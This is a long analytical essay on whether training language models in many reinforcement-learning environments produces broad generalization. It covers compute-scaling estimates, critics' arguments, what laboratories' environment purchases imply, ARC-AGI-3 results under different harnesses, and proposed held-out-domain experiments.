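Other results have the same limitation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for up to 100 times more compute in two games with generated levels, but only for performance within each game. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a training system built for steady gains over thousands of steps in science and code. Meta says that its Muse Spark model improved smoothly on tasks held out from training. The last two are the developers' own claims, and Meta's result is stronger evidence of generalization the more the held-out tasks differed from the training tasks.

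Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the predictions hold outside the training domain. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with and without some coding problems, and fitted curves to the first 200 steps. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning. The direction of the effect was also hard to predict, since training on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen and Google's Gemma in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A laboratory can therefore forecast how more training will affect a trained skill without knowing how it will affect other skills.

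Predictable gains may also be very expensive. In his December essay, Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more compute to produce an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next. Ord got there in three steps:

1. OpenAI published charts for o1, its first reasoning model, on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. For the same gain, reinforcement learning therefore needed roughly twice as many factors of ten.
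2. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times as much thinking is worth about 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly the step between GPT generations.
3. Doubling the number of factors of ten turns $10^3$ into $10^6$.

This estimate is rough because it rests largely on one kind of test, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of its o1 chart. The last step also squares the result of the second, along with any error in it. If a GPT generation is worth 300 times as much thinking instead of 1,000, the answer falls from a million to 90,000. That is still a lot of compute, so the qualitative point holds.

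Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of it. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Ten times as much would have raised the model's total training compute by a third. Another tenfold increase would then have multiplied the total by about 3.5.

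Ord's estimate is compatible with the smooth curves. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, progress is predictable but still becomes unaffordable. However, his estimate assumes a fixed relationship between compute and improvement. Khatri and colleagues' larger model outperformed their smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, so the relationship depends on the model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that earlier scaling studies hadn't examined how pretraining changes the curve. Ord's estimate also concerns more compute, not more kinds of environment. It's a good reason to doubt that running the same training for longer will be enough, but it doesn't measure how well varied training transfers.

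### The critics' premises

Patel's December essay was aimed at people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon and are also enthusiastic about the current training. He takes AGI to mean something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they won't.
2. If they will, there is no point in making them rehearse Excel and web browsers beforehand.
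3. If they won't, they can't do most jobs, because most jobs depend on skills that people pick up at work.
4. So either this training is pointless or AGI is not near.

Patel supports the third premise with a story about a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training pipeline for each task would not be worthwhile. He argues that human workers are valuable because they don't need these pipelines.

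The third premise looks fairly strong. The second is weaker, because it assumes that the ability to learn on the job would develop without the training. If varied environments produce that ability, the training isn't pointless.

Sutskever starts from a different puzzle. Models do very well on hard tests, but a coding model may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. His explanation has two parts:

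1. Laboratories have to choose which environments to build, and their teams take inspiration from the benchmarks on which they want good results.
2. Models generalize poorly from what they practise.
3. So their scores rise faster than their usefulness at work.

His argument depends on both premises, because if models generalized well, practice aimed at benchmarks would improve ordinary work too. The first premise, that companies aim practice at benchmarks, is a suspicion based on what he hears about other companies, and he thinks it happens inadvertently.

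Sutskever illustrates the second with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the student who practised less to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the one who practised more.

The comparison works because the second student needed so little practice. Outsiders see only how much practice a laboratory gave a model, which could be far more than it needed. A talented student who could practise overnight with little effort might also do 10,000 hours, and would improve by doing so. The first student also spent all that time on one subject, so the story is a stronger objection to training on ten thousand programming problems than to training on a thousand different environments.

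Sutskever also wonders whether reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on this by comparing a Qwen model before and after training on mathematics, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

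Training also had mixed effects on which problems the models could solve. It usually improved results with one attempt but often reduced the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But in BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before this training, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. So training can narrow the range of approaches a model uses and still help it with hard problems. These runs used only one or two domains, and more varied training might preserve more approaches.

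Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, convinced that language models generalize poorly. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he blames missing data, because most valuable skills barely appear in existing datasets and most work is hard to turn into an environment with a grader. He also sees a limit to recordings of experts, since it's hard to tell from them whether a different choice would also have worked. Ho expects labs to spend more than $100 billion collecting data in the coming years.

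He has financial interests on both sides. He announced a company that will sell reinforcement-learning datasets to the laboratories (Fortune, 2026), so he gains if they believe him. He also told Fortune that he holds about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, which he can't sell until after a stock-market listing and a lock-up period (Roytburg, 2026, *前OpenAI研究员手握70万美元股权,却称其估值虚高*). His public warning that laboratories are overvalued could reduce the value of those shares.

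Chetan Rane, who runs the environments business at the data company Scale AI, takes a milder view. He says in Kantrowitz (2026), *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that there is proof of some generalization "but there are fundamental limitations". More than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

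Ho and Rane have a commercial interest in the claim that generalization is weak, because weak generalization means more sales. But a vendor could also profit from the opposite claim, since an environment is worth more if it improves a model at many other things. Barnett and colleagues also sell environments, and they are optimistic about generalization. The sellers disagree about generalization but agree that laboratories should buy more, so their commercial interest is a better reason to distrust that advice than to dismiss either view of generalization. Amodei and Sutskever also have interests, since each runs a laboratory whose value depends on his being right.

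### Why a good learner might still get so much training

The simplest reply to the critics is that teaching a model once is cheaper than having it learn the same thing in every session. Suppose it costs $2 million to build environments for a popular spreadsheet program and train a model in them. Without this training, the model could still work out how to use the program each time, with an extra 50 cents of compute. Over 100 million sessions, that would cost $50 million. The laboratory should pay for the training even though its model is an excellent learner.

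Patel accepts this reply for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but says it doesn't cover most of what makes a worker useful. If a biology laboratory needs a model to recognize macrophages on its own slides 500 times, learning on the job at the same rate would cost $250, and nobody would spend $2 million to avoid that. A model can only learn such skills on the job. The reply therefore explains many of the purchases but doesn't show that a model can do the rest of a worker's job.

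Customers may also want reliability before flexibility. A model might figure out an unfamiliar expense system but make two mistakes in the process, and a company may not accept that from software it pays for. Patel had treated the laboratories' hiring of finance experts as a sign that training doesn't generalize. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay replied that OpenAI more likely wanted specialized models for high-paying customers in the near future. If so, the hiring is much stronger evidence about OpenAI's sales plans than about how it expects to reach AGI.

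This is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. People also make mistakes in a new job, and companies hire them because they become reliable after a modest amount of experience. If a model needs thousands of practice attempts to become as reliable, that is a sign of weak learning. Patel makes a related argument about slow adoption. He thinks companies would quickly find uses for models that were really comparable to human workers, because a model could read all of a company's messages in minutes.

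The most serious reply is that inefficient training can produce an efficient learner. Patel makes this point himself in his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. But a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users care about how well the model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this has been improving with more reinforcement learning.

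Amodei defends the same position by comparing training with evolution. People aren't born as blank slates, while a language model starts from random weights. He places a model's training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and its in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term learning in people. He calls it a puzzle that models need far more data than people do, but guesses that it probably doesn't matter.

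Sutskever doubts that evolution can explain the whole difference. It may have prepared people for seeing and moving, which would help explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, and people still learn them robustly. He infers that people have a better way of learning. If he is right, better learning methods are possible, but the current method might still produce a good enough learner with far more resources.

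In February, Patel pressed Amodei on why companies teach models to use Slack if a model that learns quickly within a session already exists or soon will. Amodei gave the same answer he gave about GPT-2, that the environments are meant to produce generalization. Another reader of Patel's essay proposed essentially the same thing, that rehearsing many skills in advance could be how a model learns to learn, and that the field might just be at an early stage.

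If that's correct, Patel's second premise fails. In December he argued that environment training is either pointless or a sign that AGI is distant, but his June essay largely gives up that either/or. There he calls the strength of this generalization "an open empirical question" and asks whether raising spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion would produce a humanlike intelligence within a session. His objections about unrepeatable work and lost lessons remain, but they are more modest, since they concern how far the method can go.

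A last reply is that models don't need to generalize to every job. If reinforcement learning makes them good enough at coding and research, they could discover a better learning algorithm that would handle everything else. Patel finds this very implausible because people have failed to find such an algorithm for most of a century, and these automated researchers would lack a child's basic ability to learn. He compares the plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. Roytburg reports that Ho is also sceptical of recursive self-improvement.

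Patel's intuition isn't decisive, since a researcher can find out how to build an ability without having it. Experiments on learning algorithms are also relatively easy to repeat and score, at least on small models, so models may do well in this domain without broad transfer. It is harder to judge which small results will matter at a larger scale, and checking takes longer and costs more.

His better argument is based on what laboratories buy. Automating AI research doesn't require a model that can make a consultant's slides, so a laboratory that relied entirely on this plan wouldn't pay for slide-making environments. But a laboratory might buy them because it needs revenue from tasks like slide-making to fund its research.

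### How much the purchases prove

Many of these disputes are about what to infer from the laboratories' behaviour. Laboratories know more than outsiders about how well their models generalize. The argument is that they wouldn't need to build so many environments if their models generalized well, so the models must generalize poorly.

Buying many environments is weak evidence of poor generalization, because a laboratory whose models generalized well would still have reasons to buy them. It would want to avoid having its models learn the same things repeatedly, satisfy customers, replace tasks that its models always solve, and create the variety that produces generalization.

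An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose someone starts out thinking that weak and strong generalization are equally likely. They believe that a laboratory would buy large numbers of environments with probability 0.95 if generalization were weak, and with probability 0.70 if it were strong. After learning that the laboratory does buy them, they should put the probability of weak generalization at

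$$\frac{0.95\times0.5}{0.95\times0.5+0.70\times0.5}=\frac{0.475}{0.825}\approx0.58.$$

For someone who starts at 50%, the purchases raise the probability that the models generalize poorly to about 58%. To reach 90% on this evidence alone, they would have to believe that a laboratory with strongly generalizing models would buy environments only about 11% of the time. That's hard to believe, because there are many other reasons to buy them.

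The fifth laboratory to buy environments adds much less evidence than the first, because the laboratories watch one another, hire from one another and face similar customers. If five laboratories had made the same decision independently, the probability would rise to about 82%.

Which environments a laboratory buys can be more informative than the fact that it buys them. Suppose it already trains in a copy of one messaging program and then pays full price for copies of nine others that work in nearly the same way. A model that transfers well should need few of these extra copies. If the probability of such purchases is 0.60 under weak generalization and 0.15 under strong generalization, the same calculation raises the probability of weak generalization from 50% to 80%.

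Variety alone doesn't show which of the two views is right, because Amodei would buy a wide range of environments to produce transfer, and a laboratory that had given up on transfer would buy the same range to cover more jobs. Variety is some evidence against the narrower explanation that OpenAI is building a few specialized products. The reader who suspected this said that purchases from a much wider part of the economy would count against it, and laboratories already commission tasks from many professions.

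Rane's description of the market slightly supports the critics. He says that laboratories' priorities have diverged over the past year, with some concentrating on coding, others on business customers and others perhaps on consumers. Kantrowitz expects this to produce models with different strengths, such as accounting or booking concert tickets. If skills transferred freely, a laboratory that trained heavily on coding would gain much of the accounting skill without training for it, and its choice of market would matter less. However, even a small advantage in reliability could justify specializing, and Rane has a commercial interest because he sells to these laboratories.

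How much an environment's value changes after a model has trained in many others would be even better evidence. Suppose training in a copy of an accounting program raises a model's score on that program from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points. The laboratory then trains its next model in 500 environments unrelated to accounting and tests it on the same program. If those environments transfer well, the new model might score 75% before any accounting training, and the accounting environment would add only a few points. If they transfer poorly, the model might start at 25%, and the accounting environment would add almost as much as before.

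If transfer is strong, another environment of ordinary difficulty should become less valuable as the collection grows. Total spending could still rise because laboratories would move on to harder work, so the size of the budget is a poor guide to how well models generalize. A fall in the value of new environments isn't enough to show strong transfer, since a model also gains little from an environment with a broken grader. The model would also need to score high on new environments before training on them.

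Laboratories are well placed to measure this. Huxiu reported that some Chinese laboratories already test what happens when they leave a vendor's data out of training. Outsiders mostly see prices and announcements, which reflect the value of transfer together with task difficulty, the cost of experts and customers' demands.

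## Results on unseen tasks and the tests that could decide the question

Outsiders can't inspect a lab's training environments, but they can test its finished models on tasks the lab hasn't seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, built ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, for this purpose. The best score rose from almost zero to almost perfect in six months, partly because models improved and partly because the software around them changed.

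### Games without instructions

Each game described in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The prompt states only that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit an action.

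The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures, so a player must rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the ability to carry lessons from one level to the next as one of the games' requirements.

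The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and reserves the other 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public games shouldn't be enough to do well on them. Testing a commercial model means sending the private games to the company's servers, which the foundation considers a small risk.

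The designers also needed a way to decide whether two games were really different, which Zhang and colleagues' behavioural distance does not settle. They compared the lengths of the programs needed to solve each game. Suppose the shortest programs anyone has written for two games take 400 and 600 lines. If a single program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both, the games probably have too much in common. This rule has a definite threshold, but the result depends on how short someone can make the programs.

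A score on ARC-AGI-3 is not the percentage of games that a model solves. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for unusually short solutions. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels carry more weight. A model could therefore score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. It could also match the baseline on levels that carry 62.7% of the weight and fail the rest.

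The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out those of the ten who failed. Matching the baseline means using about as many actions as a typical successful player.

### One model and two harnesses

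When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. According to ARC Prize, these can include keeping the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacting long conversations. The table gives Astra's scores on the 55 games at each reasoning-effort setting.

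| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Both columns come from the same model, so training doesn't explain the difference between them. With the adapter, Astra does better without any extra reasoning than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The standard harness discards the hidden reasoning after each turn, so a rule that Astra worked out but didn't write down may be lost. This may also be why Astra scored higher with no hidden reasoning than with a little, since a model without hidden reasoning has to put more of its thinking into its notes.

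Earlier models had the same problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it retained its reasoning and compacted conversations. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Low scores in the standard harness therefore partly reflect poor memory. Other harness details may also matter. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify whether a model should receive the grid as an image, as symbols or as a list of changes.

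TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the progress between them, because Sol's score comes from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. This is still a very large improvement, and memory features can't explain it because both models used the same harness.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. Once a frontier model has inferred the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they won.

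In another harness, Astra could write and run programs. While playing a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat when it met guards, and then wrote another program to predict the movements of patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This looks much more like working out the rules than recalling a solution.

### Whether Astra had practised on similar games

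Astra's results are good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules within a session. They are much weaker evidence about how it acquired this ability, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed all of Astra's training environments. Astra might have learned it from coding, mathematics and office work, or from thousands of grid games that resemble ARC-AGI-3.

The foundation takes the second possibility seriously because of its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. These are sets of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. A laboratory can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. Once a model has trained on millions of such puzzles, the private test contains little that is new in kind. *ARC-AGI-3* gives one piece of evidence that models had seen a lot of this material. When the foundation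 tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt didn't mention it.

ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard is meant for models without special preparation, and according to the paper, training on synthetic lookalike games should be discounted. But the foundation can't check a company's training data. Developers have also known the format since July 2025, when the foundation released three games for a preview competition, more than a year before Astra's launch. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on lookalikes.

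If Astra practised on many grid games, a private game counts as a new environment in a trained domain on the ladder of transfer described earlier. If it didn't, the game belongs to a new domain. The 99.9% score is consistent with either case. Both would be a success for varied training, since the private games have different rules from the public ones, but only the second would show that practice at ordinary work had taught Astra to handle something very different.

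Astra did well on nearly all of the 55 private games, which is evidence against a narrow trick. Narrow preparation can produce much less even results, as the foundation found when it tested harnesses that researchers had built around three of the public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with and without it. Astra's method must cover a wider range of rules, though training on a large enough collection of games resembling the private ones could also produce such a method.

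Testing the same logic in another format would help separate these explanations. Besides its benchmark, *DiG-bench* (2026) presents five text games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. If practice on grid games produced Astra's ability, Astra should do noticeably worse on text versions of private games. If it learned a general way to investigate rules, the format should matter little. The text versions can't match the originals perfectly, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature.

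In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls Astra a step change in solving novel environments. But the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short. Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, while learning a job can take months.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

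If skills transfer widely, a model that improves at one thing should improve at many others, and benchmark scores do tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that explain the most variation between models. A single component explained about half the variation. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and game playing, so a model that did well on one generally did well on the others.

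A smaller component, only borderline significant, combined good results on agentic tasks with weaker results in vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analysis's author recognized the pattern as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence that transfer has limits.

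Adam Hunt thinks models are becoming more specialized, which can happen even while all their scores rise. Suppose one model scores 40% in both coding and law, and its successor scores 80% in coding and 60% in law. The successor is better at both but also more specialized. To measure this trend, researchers would need to repeat Epoch AI's analysis for each year's models and check whether the common component accounts for less of the variation over time.

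Recent scores show both patterns. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compares Anthropic's November 2026 release with three other models on ten benchmarks. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.) The new model leads on nine. However, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes last in agentic coding and first in automating business workflows, while Claude Opus 5.5 comes second in agentic coding and last in reading charts. These differences fit Hunt's view, but a comparison at one date can't show whether specialization is growing.

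There are at least three possible causes of the common factor, and they have different implications for building environments.

The scenario most favorable to broad transfer is what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Anything that raised this ability would improve every score, so a laboratory could train on whichever tasks are easiest to grade.

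Broad coverage could produce the same pattern without any transfer. In what Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own training, but customers want many skills and laboratories work on all of them. If successive models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on two unrelated skills because their developer bought environments for both, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. A letter from DeepLearning.AI, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, similarly describes progress as piecemeal and laborious.

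Better pretraining could also raise all the scores. A larger model trained on more text starts reinforcement learning with more knowledge of medicine, programming and law. The common factor would then reflect real generality, but that generality would come from pretraining rather than from varied environments.

Some of the factor may also come from the data. Later models tend to be better at everything, so comparing models from different years produces a common trend whatever its cause. Epoch AI also estimated the many missing scores from those of the five most similar models. These estimates tend to follow the common pattern, which could make it look stronger than it is.

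An experiment could separate the three causes by starting every run from the same pretrained model, training each copy in a different domain, and comparing the gains. If transfer is strong, training in any domain should raise most scores. If coverage is the main cause, each copy should improve mostly in its own domain. If pretraining is the main cause, the common factor should already be present among models that have had no reinforcement learning.

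### Leaving whole domains out of training

The most direct test of whether more diverse environments produce broad transfer would hold out an entire domain, such as accounting, while increasing the number of training environments from other domains. In RLVE, test performance rose as training environments increased to 256, but the larger training sets included close relatives of the test puzzles. The cross-domain studies kept training and test domains separate, but each trained in only a handful of environments or domains.

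One test would be to train copies of one model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, with the same total number of rollouts and similar difficulty. The builders would remove anything that resembled the held-out domain, accounting, perhaps using the foundation's rule about shared programs. All the copies would first get some practice with accounting tools and answer formats, so that later gains didn't come from learning these. Another copy would train directly on accounting to show how much performance in that domain can improve.

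The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with different held-out domains and different random selections of environments. Five domains, four sizes and three selections make 60 runs. RLVE's run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 1,100 GPU-hours. Sixty such runs would take 66,000 GPU-hours, less than Khatri and colleagues used in one long run. Building 10,000 good environments would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

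Optimists should predict that success on held-out accounting tasks will keep rising as the training set grows and approach the result of training on accounting directly, while critics should predict that it will level off early and far short of that result. Holding out an invented domain, with rules that no textbook describes, would also be useful because a model will have read about accounting during pretraining.

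An invented example shows why the size of such an experiment matters. Suppose success in the held-out domain follows

$$\text{success}=C-A\,N^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of training environments, $C$ is the ceiling, $A$ sets the initial shortfall and $b$ sets how quickly the shortfall shrinks. The optimists' curve has $C=0.95$, $A=0.869$ and $b=0.1$. The critics' curve has $C=0.60$, $A=0.679$ and $b=0.3$.

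| Environments | Optimists' curve | Critics' curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 40% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 58% |

The two curves meet at 10 environments and again at 1,000. At 100, the curve with the lower ceiling is about three points higher, so results from a small study might even fit the wrong curve better. That difference would be hard to detect with 500 test tasks, because chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points. *Agent-World*, one of the largest experiments so far, trained on up to 1,978 environments, and at that size the curves would differ by only 1.3 points.

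Researchers may therefore be unable to tell the views apart with even careful small studies. Repeating a study of 256 environments many times would reduce the noise, but the curves don't separate clearly until there are many more environments.

Even with a 95% ceiling, the optimists' curve in this example would take about 43 million environments to reach 80%. At $20,000 each, the price of a simple website clone, they would cost about $850 billion. If the shortfall shrank at the critics' faster rate of $b=0.3$, with the same 26% starting point and 95% ceiling, about 1,600 environments would be enough. An experiment therefore has to estimate the rate as well as the ceiling.

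Anthropic has claimed a result like one from such an experiment. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company as saying that its new model controls physical robots much better than earlier ones, even on tasks "on which it has never explicitly been trained". The model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%.

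The statement says only that some robotics tasks were absent from training, so the model could have practised on others. The jump would be impressive transfer if Anthropic had left out robotics altogether. The same release improved by about 14 points on FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark, compared with 37 in robotics. The larger gain in robotics could mean that a general improvement helped most where there was the most room for it, or that Anthropic had worked on robotics directly. Astra's result also shows that near-perfect play in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee good robot control.

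### Sealed environments from independent authors

Laboratories are unlikely to publish their full training data, so outsiders need tests that are informative without it. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. This is difficult because nobody outside a laboratory knows what is unusual for its models.

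Independent authors could reduce this problem by writing environments in secret after a model's training has ended. They should come from different professions and choose their own tools, goals and graders, because environments from one group tend to share conventions. Ideally, the laboratories wouldn't know the general format in advance. ARC-AGI-3's private games were secret, but its public games showed the grid, the controls and the style.

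Optimists should expect a model's general capability score to predict its score on these environments well, even on the strangest ones. Critics should expect much weaker results wherever the work is unlike anything laboratories commonly buy. A low score is informative to both sides only if people new to the task can do it and the grader accepts correct solutions.

Choosing which results to publish could bias the answer. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them. An organization could avoid this bias by announcing the full set of environments in advance, without revealing their contents, and publishing every result.

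Benchmark designers could also write each new benchmark in two versions that need the same skills but look different, then publish examples from one and keep the other entirely secret. If scores later rose by 40 points on the published version and 35 on the secret one, most of the improvement would be general. If scores on the secret version rose by only 5 points, laboratories had probably trained on tasks resembling the published examples. Comparing the two would detect training aimed at a benchmark without laboratories having to disclose it.

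A model can fail in an unfamiliar environment because it can't discover the rules or because it can't use them. *DiG-bench* separates these causes by also running games with the rules supplied. If a model wins 30% of games without the rules and 80% with them, its main weakness is discovery, which varied environments are supposed to improve. If it instead wins only 35% with the rules, it would need better planning or more careful execution, and discovering the rules would help little.

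### Counting the practice that earlier training saves

A model trained in other domains may fail at accounting at first but learn it much faster than it would have without that training. A test that measures only its first attempts would miss this benefit.

In 2021, Hernandez and colleagues introduced a measure that they called effective data transferred. They studied language models that had trained on text before learning to predict Python code, and asked how much additional Python a model without this earlier training would need to reach the same performance. The same idea works for environments. Let $D_0(s)$ be the number of accounting tasks that a pretrained model needs to reach score $s$, and $D_1(s)$ the number it needs after reinforcement learning in other domains. The earlier training saves

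$$D_T(s)=D_0(s)-D_1(s)$$

tasks. For example, if a model needs 2,000 accounting tasks to reach 70% without training in other domains and 500 with it, the earlier training has saved 1,500 tasks. At $200 to $2,000 per task, that is worth $300,000 to $3 million. The laboratory can add up such savings over every new domain and compare the total with the cost of the varied environments.

The measure should cover several target scores. Training in other environments might greatly reduce the number of tasks a model needs to reach 30%, when it is mostly learning how to use the tools and format its answers, but make almost no difference to the number it needs to reach 80%. The two copies of the model also need the same pretraining, or the measure will include the benefits of pretraining on more text.

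Optimists should predict that the savings grow with the number of varied environments, including at high scores and in distant domains. Critics should predict small savings that mostly come from closely related tasks. The savings could even be negative, since Xi and colleagues' model learned BabyAI less well after training in ALFWorld.

This measure also better reflects what a laboratory wants. A laboratory that can teach its model accounting with 50 tasks may not care whether the model could do accounting without them. Strong transfer by this measure would reduce the number of tasks a laboratory needs in each domain, but the laboratory would still have to build environments for every domain.

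### Learning speed and the value of another environment

Varied training is supposed to make a model start from a higher level and also learn faster during a session. To measure learning within a session, researchers could freeze a model's weights and give it ten attempts at an unfamiliar task, first with its memory intact and then with its memory wiped after every attempt. If the success rate rose from 30% to 60% with memory but stayed at 30% without it, the 30-point gain would be due to learning within the session.

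Optimists should predict that the gain from the first attempt to the tenth increases with the number of training environments, while critics should predict that more environments mostly raise the first-attempt score, because more tasks are already familiar. If first-attempt scores rise from 30% to 50% and tenth-attempt scores from 60% to 80%, the model has become more capable, but it still improves by the same 30 points over ten attempts.

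The test has to rule out the possibility that a model succeeds by recognizing a familiar task. Kirsch and colleagues' networks went through a phase in which they improved during a session only because they had identified a training task. An environment that breaks a normal convention would expose this, such as a program whose save button discards changes. A model that has recognized an ordinary office program will keep losing its work, while one that learns from the results will stop pressing the button. Researchers should also count the actions a model takes before it first shows that it understands the rules, since ARC Prize found that frontier models play efficiently once they understand them.

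Longer test sessions would be more relevant to employment. A model that learns a small game in minutes may still forget a customer's preferences after two weeks, or fail to connect a mistake with a complaint that arrives days later. Researchers could measure learning over an hour, a day and a month of simulated work. If training on varied environments improves learning only over an hour, it would be useful for short tasks but wouldn't replace the months of experience that workers gain on the job.

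Finally, laboratories could record whether each new environment matters less as their collection grows. The effect on a held-out domain alone wouldn't settle the question, because both curves in the invented example flatten. From 1,000 to 10,000 environments, success rises by nine points on the optimists' curve and four on the critics'. The gain from one more environment would be far too small to measure on either curve, so laboratories would need to add environments in large groups.

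It would be more informative to measure how much training in a new environment raises the model's score there, as in the comparison described earlier. Optimists should predict that this gain will shrink as the collection of training environments grows, while critics should predict that it will stay about the same in unfamiliar domains. For a fair comparison, the laboratory would have to choose the new environments at random from a list fixed in advance. Otherwise it might add harder ones as its models improve, which would keep the gains large even if transfer was strong.

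The benefit of adding environments may differ between domains. After training on a hundred office programs, a model might gain almost nothing from another one and still be no better at laboratory work. Academic researchers can look for such differences with small models, but testing 100,000 environments on a frontier model would require a large AI developer. The developer could publish the scores and the number of environments at each step without revealing the environments.
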